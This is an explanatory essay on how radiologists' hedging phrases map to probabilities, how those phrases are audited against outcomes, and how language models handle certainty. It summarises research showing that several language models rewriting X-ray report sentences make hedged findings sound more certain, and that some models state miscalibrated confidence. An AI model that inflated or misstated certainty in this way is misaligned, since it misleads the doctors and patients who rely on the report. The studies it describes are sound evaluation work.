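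The next choice is between single values and ranges. Single values such as "about 75%" are easy to remember and to check against outcomes. But using them assumes that a radiologist can tell a 75% chance from a 65% one, which few people would claim to do from a hazy X-ray. Zewe describes a related objection from MIT researchers, who argue that a phrase like "likely" doesn't stand for a single number. Single values also leave gaps, so a radiologist who is 85% sure of pneumonia has to choose between "probable", at about 75%, and "consistent with", at over 90%.

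Adjoining ranges, like those in BI-RADS, leave no gaps, but they create sharp cutoffs. A 10% risk of breast cancer belongs in 4A and an 11% risk in 4B, although nobody could tell the two apart by eye. This cutoff does little harm because women in both categories have a biopsy. The 2% cutoff matters more because it affects whether a woman has one. For a general lexicon, the best compromise is probably a typical value with a range around it, such as "probable: about 75%, range 60–85%". The hospital could then check the typical value against outcomes, and the range would keep readers from mistaking it for a measurement.

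### Words, numbers or both

A report can use a lexicon's words without defining them, which suits colleagues who have learned the lexicon but not a patient who has never seen it. Printing a key in each report is better, and putting the number beside each phrase, as in "probable pneumonia (about 75%)", should be better still. A doctor who copies the sentence then copies the number too, and if a model later rewrites the report, a reviewer can check whether the number changed.

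Percentages alone would remove the ambiguity of words, but they make false precision worse. They also lose the ordinary meaning of "probable", which may still be useful to readers who are uncomfortable with percentages. If a report uses both, the word and the percentage may not match. When a model's rewrite says "probably pneumonia (about 50%)", the reader has to decide which to believe. A reviewer can see that mistake, but couldn't if the report used only words and the model changed "possible" to "probably".

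Some phrases can be misread even when the lexicon gives them a number. "Less likely" means about 25% in the lexicon, but in ordinary English it compares two things. A radiologist who writes "pneumonia, less likely atelectasis" may mean only that atelectasis is less likely than pneumonia. "Improbable" might have been a safer choice, though the surveys don't include it.

### What to do about "cannot exclude"

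"Cannot exclude" causes the most trouble because it gives no probability. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *How is terminology between radiologists and primary care providers interpreted?*, many doctors gave "cannot exclude metastatic disease" the lowest likelihood available. Even researchers who study the wording have to judge how to classify it. In *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues (2026) sorted 983 CT reports from a Bangkok hospital into negative, indeterminate and positive by their wording alone, and counted "cannot be excluded", "possible" and "probable" as indeterminate.

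They then asked two other radiologists to reread the 152 indeterminate reports, without the images, and work out what the writer had meant. The reviewers reclassified 33 of them as negative, leaving 119 indeterminate. Only one of the 33 was for a patient who had appendicitis. In another, the radiologist had written "acute appendicitis cannot be excluded" about an appendix 7 mm across, and the reviewers concluded that the writer considered it normal. So radiologists sometimes use hedges of this kind when they don't really suspect disease.

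A lexicon should therefore drop "cannot exclude" and make the writer choose between two different statements. If the radiologist means that the disease is improbable, the report should give the probability. Waite and colleagues give the example of a simple 4 cm ovarian cyst in a postmenopausal woman. The radiologist can report it as category 2 in O-RADS, a system like BI-RADS for the ovaries, instead of adding that cancer "cannot be excluded". Category 2 means that the finding is almost certainly benign, with a risk of important cancer below 0.5%.

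The other possibility is that the scan can't show whether the patient has the condition. An ordinary chest X-ray can look normal in someone with a blood clot in the lung, so "cannot exclude a clot" may describe a limit of X-rays rather than a finding about this patient. In that case, no lexicon term fits. The report should state that the X-ray can't show whether there is a clot and, if the doctor is worried about one, name the test that can.

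### Rewriting an impression

Suppose the invented chest X-ray report from earlier had a longer impression:

"Patchy opacity at the right lung base, possible pneumonia. Atelectasis could have this appearance. Findings suggest a small effusion. Underlying mass cannot be excluded."

An effusion is fluid around the lung. To put a report's findings into the Sloan Kettering lexicon, someone has to ask the radiologist how likely each one is.

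| Original wording | Radiologist's estimate | Lexicon wording |
|---|---|---|
| "possible pneumonia" | 40% | "possible pneumonia" |
| "atelectasis could have this appearance" | 25% | "atelectasis less likely" |
| "findings suggest a small effusion" | 80% | "probable small effusion" |
| "underlying mass cannot be excluded" | 3% | "underlying mass unlikely" |

With numbers added, the new impression reads:

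"There is a patchy opacity at the right lung base. Pneumonia is possible (about 50%), and atelectasis is less likely (about 25%). A small effusion is probable (about 75%). An underlying mass is unlikely (under 10%)."

The family doctor can now see that the mass is a remote possibility and that the effusion is probably real. But the rewrite has also changed the probability of pneumonia from 40% to "about 50%", the closest option in the lexicon. This rounding is tolerable if everyone knows about it. Otherwise, a test comparing the new report with the radiologist's private estimate would count the ten-point difference as a distortion.

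A language model can't fill in the middle column from the text. Lakhani and colleagues suggest that software could convert equivalent terms to a standard lexicon. That seems safe for words such as "probably" and "likely", which the radiologists they surveyed rated an average of 3.70 and 3.67 on the five-point scale. But the writer of "cannot be excluded" could have meant 3% or 30%. A model that changed it to "unlikely" without the writer's confirmation would be stating a certainty that the writer hadn't expressed.

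### What standard terms leave out

McCoubrie prefers to explain doubt in free text in the conclusion, as a radiologist would to a colleague, perhaps with an invitation to discuss the case. Free text can give the reason for the doubt, which the rewritten impression, "Possible pneumonia (about 50%)", leaves out. The radiologist may have hesitated because the image was blurred, because the patient had an old scar or because nobody mentioned a fever, and each would call for a different response from the family doctor. A fixed lexicon also misses how the surrounding text changes the certainty of a phrase, according to *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports* (2026), which instead presents a language model that estimates certainty from the report.

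These are good reasons to add an explanation, but not to leave out the standard term, because free text alone brings back the problem the lexicon was meant to solve. A radiologist can include both, as in "possible pneumonia (about 50%); the image is blurred by movement".

The loss is greater when a lexicon also comes with rules for choosing the term. Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues tried two schemes that assigned "negative", "possible", "probable" or "positive" from the width of the appendix and three other signs on the CT scan. The first scheme put 46.1% of patients in the two middle groups and the second put 27.9% there, whereas the radiologists' own reports had left only 15.5% indeterminate. The radiologists had evidently used information that the rules left out. Only 12.5% of the "possible" patients in the first scheme and 19.4% in the second had appendicitis. A doctor used to Sloan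 Kettering's "possible" would have expected about half, so a reader has to know which lexicon the writer used.

### Using the same words and still being wrong

A shared vocabulary doesn't stop a writer from changing the certainty by accident. The Brazilian panel compared an ordinary report with a structured one that used lexicon terms. In the structured report, a new lesion near the liver's main vessels was "suspicious for metastasis" in the findings section but "consistent with metastasis" in the impression. In the Sloan Kettering lexicon, on which the panel had based the example, the first phrase means about 75% certainty and the second means over 90%. The fixed terms do make the slip easy to spot, since a program could flag it by comparing the two phrases. More than 88% of the panel's members thought the structured report was better for guiding decisions, but this is weak evidence for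 the lexicon because the two reports also differed in layout.

A department's errors are harder to spot when its members all use the same phrase for the same kind of image but misjudge how often the disease is present. Zewe reports that radiologists tended to be overconfident when they wrote "very likely" and underconfident when they wrote "possibly". Giving those phrases official percentages would not correct either tendency, and might make the errors more persuasive.

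BI-RADS is open to the same problem despite its precise definitions. Kaplan and Aydemir cite a large series in which 34% of category 4 findings and 81% of category 5 findings proved to be cancer. Category 5 is supposed to mean at least a 95% chance of cancer, so by that standard the radiologists in the series were overconfident, although Kaplan and Aydemir take the figures as support for the ranges. The discrepancy came to light because BI-RADS has included auditing from the start, so breast clinics routinely compare their categories with biopsy results. The 2025 edition extends the basic audit to category 3, so clinics can now check how many of their "probably benign" findings turned out to be cancer.

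## Turning hedges into probabilities and checking them against outcomes

Breast clinics can audit their reports because every report contains a category with a stated risk. Most other radiology reports contain only sentences, so to audit them, researchers have to turn each hedge into a probability and then find out which patients had the disease.

In the simplest conversion, a program looks for hedging phrases from a fixed list and labels each finding as present, uncertain or absent. These labels are enough to count how many patients clearly have pneumonia, but "most likely pneumonia" and "pneumonia less likely" both become "uncertain", so the label would stay the same if a language model changed "less likely" to "most likely".

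*Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to measure the information such labels discard. In 1,473 chest X-ray reports, annotators had marked 2,066 of 14,049 findings as tentative. Pneumonia was tentative in 214 of its 439 mentions. When the researchers converted those 214 hedges to probabilities, the results ranged from 10% to 87%, but a three-way label treats them all alike. Such a label discards much less information about pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), which was tentative in only 11 of 908 mentions.

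Radiologists leave some findings out of their reports, so there is no hedge to convert into a probability. For example, a radiologist who writes "congestive heart failure" may not add that the heart is enlarged. Rabaey and colleagues had experts list the signs that usually accompany 14 diagnoses, and used the lists to add 4,761 implied findings to the reports. They gave each implied finding the same probability as its diagnosis, so if heart failure is 80% likely, an enlarged heart is 80% likely too. They acknowledge that this is too simple, because a radiologist may be surer of one sign than of another.

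### Ranking phrases by comparison

Instead of surveying doctors about each phrase, Rabaey and colleagues had language models compare hedged sentences two at a time.

The researchers first had Gemini, Google's language model, pick out the words that expressed doubt about each tentative finding. This has to be done finding by finding because in a phrase like "may be pneumonia, less likely atelectasis", "may" applies to the pneumonia and "less likely" to the atelectasis. The researchers kept the 42 phrases that appeared at least ten times. The most common was "or", with 373 uses, followed by "likely" (239) and "may" (215). Surveys of hedges tend to overlook "or", even though a radiologist who writes "pneumonia or atelectasis" has not committed to either diagnosis.

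The 42 phrases form 861 pairs. For each pair, four models read two example sentences and chose the one that made the finding sound more certainly present. Each model did this ten times per pair with freshly sampled sentences, making 34,440 comparisons in total. The researchers replaced the name of the finding with a placeholder so that the models would judge the wording and not the disease. As a result, the scale can't show whether "likely" means something different for lung cancer than for heart failure, as the Stanford survey suggested it does.

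TrueSkill, a rating system for video game players, then turned the comparisons into a ranking. Each phrase started with a rating of 25, gained points when a model picked it as the more certain one, and lost points when a model picked the other phrase. Unexpected results moved the ratings further than expected ones. The final ratings ranged from 7.07 for "less likely" to 43.44 for "most likely".

To check the ranking, two radiologists, an internist, an oncologist and two general practitioners each judged the same 50 pairs of phrases. On average they agreed with the ranking on 78% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Both radiologists scored 80%. The internist agreed most often, at 86%, and one of the general practitioners least often, at 66%. The ranking is therefore a reasonable guide to how doctors in general understand the phrases, but it would misrepresent how some individual readers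 understand them. The four models agreed with one another on 86% to 87% of their own comparisons, perhaps because they learned from similar text.

Finally, the researchers placed each of the 2,066 tentative findings on the scale by comparing its sentence with similarly rated phrases until its rank settled. This took about 25 rounds and cost 4.5 cents per finding on average. Rating whole sentences takes context into account, so "probably pneumonia" and "probably pneumonia given the patient's history" can receive different ratings even though they contain the same hedge. Such comparisons also suit the study of rewriting, and *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) uses them to rank chest X-ray text by certainty.

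### From a ranking to a percentage

A rating of 30 means nothing to a doctor, so Rabaey and colleagues convert each rating, μ, to a probability, p, with an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.089(μ − 24.89)))

A rating of 24.89 gives exactly 50%. A rating of 30 is 5.11 higher, and multiplying that difference by 0.089 gives 0.455. Since e^(−0.455) is about 0.634, p is 1 ÷ 1.634, or about 61%.

Two radiologists each read ten sentences containing "less likely" and ten containing "most likely", the two ends of the ranking, and wrote down how probable each finding sounded. Their averages were 17.0% and 83.9%. The researchers chose the two constants so that the curve passes through both averages, and they used the curve to calculate every other percentage.

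The method's main weakness is that it relies on two radiologists' answers. Suppose they had put "less likely" at 25%, as Sloan Kettering's lexicon does, and "most likely" at 90%. The ranking would be the same, but a rating of 30 would mean 73% instead of 61%. The published margins of error around the two averages are only about two points either way, but they reflect how much these two people's answers varied, and the surveys give strong reason to expect that other radiologists would answer differently. Rabaey and colleagues call for a larger panel.

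The spacing between the phrases is also doubtful. TrueSkill ratings depend on how reliably one phrase beats another, not on how far apart they are in meaning. If the models always ranked "probable" just above "likely", their ratings would move apart and the curve would convert that gap into a difference of several percentage points, even if every reader thought the difference in meaning trivial.

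The scale is therefore better for detecting that a sentence has become more or less certain than for assigning it a probability. It also measures only how likely a finding sounds, not whether the patient had pneumonia.

### Calibration error

Once a phrase has a probability, researchers can compare that probability with outcomes. In an invented example, a radiology department uses "likely" for 75% and "possible" for 50%. Over a year, its radiologists describe 100 findings as likely and another 100 as possible. Later tests confirm 60 of the likely findings and 40 of the possible ones.

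| Phrase | Stated probability | Findings | Confirmed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "likely" | 75% | 100 | 60% | 15 points |
| "possible" | 50% | 100 | 40% | 10 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by how many findings are in each group:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all findings × size of the gap)

Here that is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.125, or 12.5 points. Zero would be perfect.

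The summary figure doesn't show whether the department was overconfident or underconfident. If tests had confirmed 90 of the "likely" findings, the gap would still be 15 points, but the department would have been underconfident. Readers therefore also need the table or a graph of its numbers.

Small samples also make it hard to audit rare diseases or individual doctors. With 60 of 100 findings confirmed, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%, so the department can be fairly sure that 75% was too high. But if a single radiologist had used "likely" ten times and been right six times, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 85%, which is too wide a range to tell whether that radiologist was overconfident.

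### Phrases that cover a range

The calculation above assumes that "likely" means exactly 75%. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each phrase a distribution, a curve showing how much weight each probability between 0% and 100% should get. According to Zewe, most of the weight for "consistent with" falls between 90% and 100%, while "may represent" has a broad hump around 50%.

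The curves for radiology come from a survey of 142 radiologists. For "possibly", 17.6% of respondents matched the word to 10–25%, the most common range. Almost as many (16.9%) matched it to the much wider range of 25–75%, 4.9% to 5% or less, and 0.7% to above 75%. These shares add up to only about 40%, probably because the survey gave radiologists a level of certainty and asked them to choose a phrase for it, as did the Brigham survey described earlier, also of 142 radiologists. If so, the curves show what radiologists mean when they write a phrase, which may differ from what a family doctor or patient understands by it.

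To calculate the calibration error, Wang and colleagues divide each finding among several probability groups in proportion to its phrase's curve. In a simplified version of the invented example, "likely" has a quarter of its weight at 60%, half at 75% and a quarter at 90%, so each "likely" finding is split among those three groups in the same proportions. If tests confirm 60 of the 100 findings, the confirmed share is therefore 60% in every group. The groups' probabilities differ from that share by 0, 15 and 30 points, and the weighted average of these gaps is 15 points, the same as before.

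If tests confirm 75 findings, the error is zero with a single value of 75%, but with the curve the gaps are 15, 0 and 15 points, and their weighted average is 7.5. A broad phrase used on its own therefore produces some error with the curve method even when its average is exactly right. Errors calculated from curves should not be compared with errors calculated from single values.

Curves give more stable results than single values. Wang and colleagues use 100 narrow groups, and phrases with overlapping curves share many of them, so the graph of stated against observed frequency is smooth and hardly changes when the researchers alter the number of groups. With single values, moving a boundary can shift a whole phrase into another group and change the graph.

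### Checking X-ray reports against CT scans

Wang and colleagues applied this to 2,662 pairs of reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital. Each pair described a chest X-ray and a chest CT of the same patient, taken within 12 hours of each other. They treated the X-ray report as the prediction and the CT report as the truth, because CT shows the chest in three dimensions and in much more detail.

A language model, Llama 3 8B, extracted the findings and their hedges from both sets of reports. On about 150 hand-labelled reports, it was right for 97% of items from X-ray reports and 91% of items from CT reports, so some apparent radiologist errors are extraction errors. When a CT radiologist hedged a finding, the researchers counted it as partly confirmed, with a weight equal to the probability that the radiologist's phrase meant a likelihood above 50%.

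The results Zewe describes come from these reports. The radiologists were underconfident at the bottom of the scale and overconfident at the top. By disease, they were underconfident about atelectasis and overconfident about infection. Their phrases therefore differed less in actual outcomes than the wording suggested. Wang and colleagues note that this fits older psychological research on how people perceive probabilities.

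The errors also differed by radiologist. "Bo" often wrote "may" where "Christen" favoured "likely" (the names are invented). Another, "Avinash", had a graph shaped much like Bo's but a larger overall error. Correcting every radiologist's "likely" by the same amount would therefore reduce some radiologists' errors and increase others'.

Some of the underconfidence may come from the choice of patients. Doctors don't usually order a CT scan within hours of a clear X-ray unless something else worries them, so patients with an "absent" finding and a same-day CT scan were probably sicker than most people with clear X-rays. CT scans also show small areas of collapsed lung that no radiologist could see on an X-ray. In both cases, the CT report would contradict even the best possible reading of the X-ray. The study shows that radiologists' words didn't match CT results in these patients, but it doesn't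 show how well the same words would match CT results for everyone who has a chest X-ray.

### Recommending different phrases

If a weather service's 80% forecasts come true 60% of the time, it can publish 60% instead. A radiologist who writes "likely" has no number to adjust and can only choose another phrase. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate which phrases to replace, using optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving material from one set of piles to another with the least total work.

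Here the piles are the uses of each phrase. Moving a finding from "likely" to "possible" is scored by the resulting change in the calibration error, with a negative score when the error falls. The method looks for the plan with the lowest total score. The recommended plan may replace a phrase every time or only part of the time, such as changing 30% of a radiologist's uses of "likely" to "maybe". The method can't identify which 30% to change, because it uses only totals, not the images.

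In the invented department, moving all 100 "likely" findings to "possible" would give 200 "possible" findings, of which tests confirmed 100. That 50% rate matches the probability assigned to "possible", so the calibration error would fall from 12.5 points to zero. But the corrected reports would be less useful, because they would no longer separate the group with a 60% chance of disease from the group with a 40% chance.

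Wang and colleagues advise against following a recommendation to turn every "present" into "maybe", because the reports would lose much of their information. Their method includes a penalty for changing how often each phrase appears. A larger penalty keeps usage closer to the original but leaves more calibration error.

The paper gives two versions of its recommendation for atelectasis. In the text, it recommends that radiologists write "may" instead of "absent", but in a figure caption, it recommends "may" instead of "present". Both passages describe the problem as underconfidence. Changing "absent" to "may" would correct this by raising the stated certainty that atelectasis is present. Changing "present" to "may" would lower that certainty and make the underconfidence worse, so the caption is almost certainly a mistake. For edema (fluid in the lungs), where the problem was overconfidence,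 both passages recommend replacing "present" and "likely" with "may".

Even the correct version of the advice is awkward, because a radiologist who sees no atelectasis would have to write that there may be some, and many patients would read about a possible problem that nobody had seen. The researchers point out that rewording can't fix this part of the graph, and that fixing it would require better detection of who does not have atelectasis. It would be more honest to state how poorly X-rays show small areas of collapse than to add a new hedge.

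The recommended changes reduced the calibration error for both conditions on the researchers' held-out reports. When Zewe wrote about the work, it was not yet known whether radiologists would accept such advice or could follow it while dictating.

### Phrases and numbers from language models

The same calculation works for a language model that answers a question and states its confidence. The outcome is then whether the answer was right. Wang and colleagues tested models that were current in 2024, and had them express confidence either as a free choice of number or as one of 12 phrases, from "impossible" to "definitely". On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the phrases were much better calibrated:

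| Model | Error with numbers | Error with phrases | Numbers after correction | Phrases after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The two right-hand columns show that phrases lost their advantage after correction, when their errors were similar to those of numbers. The researchers fitted a simple curve to convert the models' stated probabilities into more realistic ones, and used optimal transport to correct the phrases. The models had been stating numbers that were far too high, which is easy to correct with a set of questions whose answers are known.

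GPT-4o had supplied the probabilities for the phrases itself, so they looked better calibrated than they would have to a human reader. In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues took the phrases and their values from a survey of 123 people, mostly students. GPT-4o's error on the same questions was 0.37 with the survey's set and 0.26 with its own. A model can therefore be fairly well calibrated by the values it gives its phrases and still mislead a patient who interprets them differently.

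In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate a probability for each phrase from a model's hedged answers to questions with known solutions. They choose the values that best predict whether an answer was right. Phrases with similar wording get similar values unless the data clearly separate them, which helps with rare phrases. For GPT-4o on science questions, "almost certain" corresponded to a probability of 0.677, compared with 0.92 in surveys of people, and "very likely" to 0.355, compared with 0.853.

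That last figure is probably unreliable. "Can" and "reasonable to assume" also scored exactly 0.355, and plain "likely" scored 0.000, which would mean that GPT-4o was always wrong when it used the word. These values suggest that some phrases appeared only a handful of times in the 300 or so training questions. The broader result is more convincing. When the researchers scored GPT-4o's hedges on school maths problems using human meanings, the hedges separated right answers from wrong ones worse than chance. With the learned values, they did somewhat better than chance.

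On written medical exam questions, GPT-4o's calibration error was 0.127 with the learned values and 0.026 after the researchers corrected those values by fitting a further curve to questions with known answers. A hospital could do the same with a model's hedges about X-rays, but it would need confirmed diagnoses for hundreds of patients and would have to repeat the work for each new model.

### Risk words in newer models

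In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models, including several from the GPT-5 family and Claude 4.5, which are newer than GPT-4o. They gave each model 11 words, one at a time and without context, and had it assign each word a probability ten times. The models ranked the words in the same order as people do, but most of their probabilities were a little higher. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%.

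If a model uses "unlikely" for higher probabilities than a patient would, a patient who reads that a complication is unlikely will think the risk is lower than the model estimated, even if that estimate is correct.

Petridis and colleagues also had each model choose a phrase for a given percentage, then asked it separately what percentage that phrase meant. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original percentages by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was off by 15 points. Four small models were off by 26 to 28 points, worse than the 25-point average error they would get by answering 50% every time. So even a good model shifts a probability by several points on average when a report goes from numbers to words and back, and a small model may lose nearly all the information.

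Some of the loss is unavoidable, because a model that uses 15 phrases can't distinguish 100 percentages. For GPT-5.5, the unavoidable part was about 1.7 of the 4.5 points, and the rest came from inconsistency.

Predictions also differ in how firmly the evidence supports them. A 40% chance of pneumonia based on thousands of similar patients is a steadier estimate than one based on a blurred image and little else. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether models could put both the likelihood of an event and the certainty of the prediction into words. They simulated 100 predictions, each a set of 100 probabilities clustered tightly or loosely around some value. Nine models then chose one of seven words for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

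GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, where 1 is perfect. The score measures whether stronger words went with higher values and whether the model used the full list. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues call it calibration, but it doesn't measure whether events came true. In a separate check, GPT-5.4's likelihood words differed from the probability ranges experts assign to them by an average of 8 points, compared with 24 to 41 for weaker models.

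All the models expressed certainty with a few moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", however tightly the probabilities clustered. Giving them the summary figures did not help, so the difficulty was in choosing the words, not in the arithmetic. Part of GPT-5.4's low certainty score came from how the researchers defined certainty. The score rose to 0.57 when they used the spread of the probabilities instead, but this was still far below its score for likelihood. A strong model can now be trusted to turn "40%" into a sensible word, but not to convey how certain that estimate is.

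### Confidence in generated reports

For a model that writes radiology reports, the probability of the disease and the model's confidence that what it has written is right are two different things to calibrate. If a model writes "possible pneumonia" and adds a confidence of 8 out of 10, the score may mean that "possible pneumonia" is probably a fair description of the image. It does not mean that the patient has an 80% chance of pneumonia.

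Some report generators, including the one in *UR2-MLLM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026), learn radiologists' hedges. A model that copies these hedges faithfully will presumably also copy radiologists' calibration errors, such as using "likely" for infections that CT scans often fail to confirm.

In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, to judge its own chest X-ray reports more accurately. The model wrote findings and rated its confidence in them from 0 to 10, and it received the highest rewards when its confidence matched the quality of the report. It was very overconfident before training. Training reduced its calibration error from 0.642 to 0.106 for whole reports and from 0.438 to 0.239 for single sentences, while the quality of the reports stayed about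 the same.

Another language model judged correctness by comparing each generated report with a radiologist's report on the same X-ray. A generated sentence therefore counted as correct if it repeated the radiologist's mistake, and as wrong if it correctly reported something the radiologist had missed. The results show how well the model predicted agreement with a radiologist, which is a weaker test than comparison with CT scans.

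Sentence confidence was of some use for choosing what to check:

| Model's confidence after training | Sentences | Supported by the radiologist's report |
|---|---|---|
| any | 6,317 | 42.1% |
| 6 or more | 4,634 | 47.1% |
| 8 or more | 2,106 | 56.0% |
| 10 | 53 | 64.2% |

Sentences with higher confidence ratings tended to be more reliable. But the model gave its top rating to only 53 sentences, and more than a third of those had no support in the radiologist's report. Deleting the low-confidence sentences made the reports much less complete, because many of those sentences were correct. Bani-Harouni and colleagues recommend flagging low-confidence sentences for a radiologist to review.

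Three raters also scored every sentence in 50 reports. Measured against their average scores, the trained model's calibration error was 0.099, compared with 0.537 for the untrained model. The correlation between the trained model's confidence and the raters' scores was only 0.268, where 1 is perfect. Its confidence roughly matched the quality of its reports on average, but was still a poor guide to which reports were good and which were bad.

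## Testing whether rewriting alone changes the certainty

Researchers can test whether a rewrite changes the stated certainty by comparing it with the original report, so they don't need to know whether the patient had pneumonia. *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* lists poorly conveyed diagnostic uncertainty among the risks of simplifying reports, but the review by Alabed and colleagues focused on ratings and readability. Belem, Wu and colleagues measured changes in stated certainty directly in *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), with no user pressing the model toward an answer.

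### Comparing a rewrite with its source

Suppose c(text) is the stated certainty of a text on a scale from 0 to 1. The shift in one rewrite is then:

shift = c(rewrite) − c(source)

The distortion rate is the share of rewrites with a nonzero shift. Belem and colleagues also report upward and downward shifts separately. If 20 of 100 rewrites sound more certain than their sources and 10 sound less certain, the distortion rate is 30%, and the model raises certainty twice as often as it lowers it.

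Changes in certainty are hard to measure. The researchers first tried classifiers that score each sentence separately, which detected when a sentence lost certainty but mostly missed when one gained it. One classifier gave a finding that "suggested" something 0.997 out of 1, so a version with "strongly support" could hardly score higher. Similarity scores, a common way to check that a rewrite keeps its meaning, don't help either. When the researchers deliberately made sentences more or less certain, the typical similarity to the original stayed close to the maximum.

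They therefore had a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the texts side by side. The texts are labelled "Text A" and "Text B", with no indication of which is the original, and the model picks one of five verdicts from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. It then repeats the comparison with the order reversed, because the order can affect the verdict. If both verdicts favour the same text but to different degrees, the weaker one stands. If they contradict each other, the pair counts as unchanged. In the tests on science text, this happened with 7% to 18% of pairs, depending on the task and the model that wrote the rewrites.

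### How good the judge is

The researchers tested an earlier version of the judge on science sentences that other models had edited to sound more certain, less certain or equally certain. It caught 99 of 100 decreases and 91 of 100 increases. Among 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, it found a shift in 13, nine upward and four downward. A model that never distorted anything might therefore still show a distortion rate of about 13%, with more increases than decreases. That figure may overstate the judge's error, since three human annotators also agreed poorly about the supposedly equal pairs, and some pairs may really have differed in certainty.

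Belem and colleagues then compared the judge with people. They recruited 138 American adults with university degrees and kept the answers of 129, each of whom compared 20 pairs of texts from a pool of 240. People often disagreed about which text sounded more certain (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25). They measured how closely each person's verdicts followed the others' average verdict, using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect agreement. The average person scored 0.34 and the judge 0.47.

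The judge therefore predicts how the average reader interprets a text better than one randomly chosen reader would. But all 240 pairs came from science writing, so nobody has checked whether the judge interprets "suspicious for" as a radiologist or patient would.

### Results for chest X-ray sentences

For radiology, the researchers took 800 sentences from the findings sections of chest X-ray reports at a Boston hospital. Five models paraphrased each sentence and, in a separate task, simplified it for a patient.

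| Model | Certainty changed in paraphrases | Certainty changed in simplified versions | More certain (average of both tasks) | Less certain (average of both tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.8% | 12.5% | 14% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.1% | 20.1% | 16% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.3% | 26.8% | 15% | 10% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31.1% | 18.2% | 16% | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.3% | 26.0% | 12% | 20% |

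Four of the five models raised the certainty more often than they lowered it, and Llama 3.3 did the reverse. One simplified sentence described an opacity "concerning for pneumonia" as "indicating a strong likelihood of pneumonia".

Simplifying changes more words than paraphrasing, yet it distorted certainty less in four models. This may be because the simplification prompt included instructions to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations, while the paraphrasing prompt contained only a request for a one-sentence paraphrase.

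These rates are probably higher than ordinary reports would show, because the researchers chose half of the sentences for being uncertain. Most models inflated 25% to 30% of the least certain sentences and deflated fewer than 16% of the most certain ones. The researchers did not test impressions, the sections doctors are most likely to read and copy.

The rates also depend heavily on the judge. When Belem and colleagues rescored the sentences with one of the classifiers, the distortion rate fell to between 6% and 13% for paraphrases and between 3% and 6% for simplified versions. The classifier probably missed many increases in certainty, but most of the shifts it found were upward, even for Llama. The evidence that models inflate certainty is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much they inflate it, and Llama may have looked like an exception only because of the original judge. GPT-5.4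 nano's 12.5% for simplified sentences is no higher than the original judge's false-alarm rate, so it is weak evidence of any distortion.

Many shifts may also be too small to matter. In a task that turned scientific findings into news sentences, distortion ranged from 44% to 75%, but from 4% to 16% when the researchers counted only "clearly" verdicts.

Larger models were not consistently better at paraphrasing the X-ray sentences. The rate of changed certainty was 25.8% for GPT-5.4 nano, 11.1% for the mid-sized GPT-5.4 mini and 19.0% for the full GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 mini was also the judge, so it could have favoured its own paraphrases, but the classifier ranked the three models in the same order. In the Claude family, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 all had rates between 27% and 29%. The tests ran from March to May 2026, so they don't cover later models.

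It is still unclear why models inflate certainty. Removing hedges shortens a text, and shorter rewrites were more likely to sound certain, but in the news task models still inflated certainty when the length changed by no more than one word. A model's belief about a scientific claim didn't predict which way it would shift the certainty. Belem and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to sound confident from science journalism, or from training that rewards decisive answers, but they didn't test either idea.

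### Whole reports

When the models rewrote the entire findings section, the certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of the sentences that the judge could match to the original. This is limited reassurance, because most sentences in a findings section are plain statements such as "The right lung is clear", which leave little to distort. A findings section in this collection has about six sentences. If shifts occurred independently, a 2% rate would mean that about 11% of reports contained at least one shift, and a 5% rate about 26%. The share would be lower if the shifts were concentrated in a few reports.

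The method can also miss changes. The judge started from the sentences in the rewrite, so it would have nothing to compare if a model left out "Atelectasis could have this appearance." The pneumonia would then seem more certain to a reader, because the main alternative diagnosis was missing. Belem and colleagues also did not check the whole-report judge against independent human ratings.

A checker may also be more lenient with a long text. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers plant a known change of certainty in a sentence, then see whether a checker approves it more readily when rewritten prose surrounds it. A hospital could do the same by changing "possible" to "probable" in some of its simplified reports and counting how many of the changes its checker catches.

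### Several rewrites in a row

One report may go through several rewrites. For instance, one model may shorten it for a referral letter, another may simplify it for the patient, and a chatbot may then summarise the simplified version. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase a sentence and then repeatedly paraphrase its own output until it had produced five versions. They compared each version with the original sentence.

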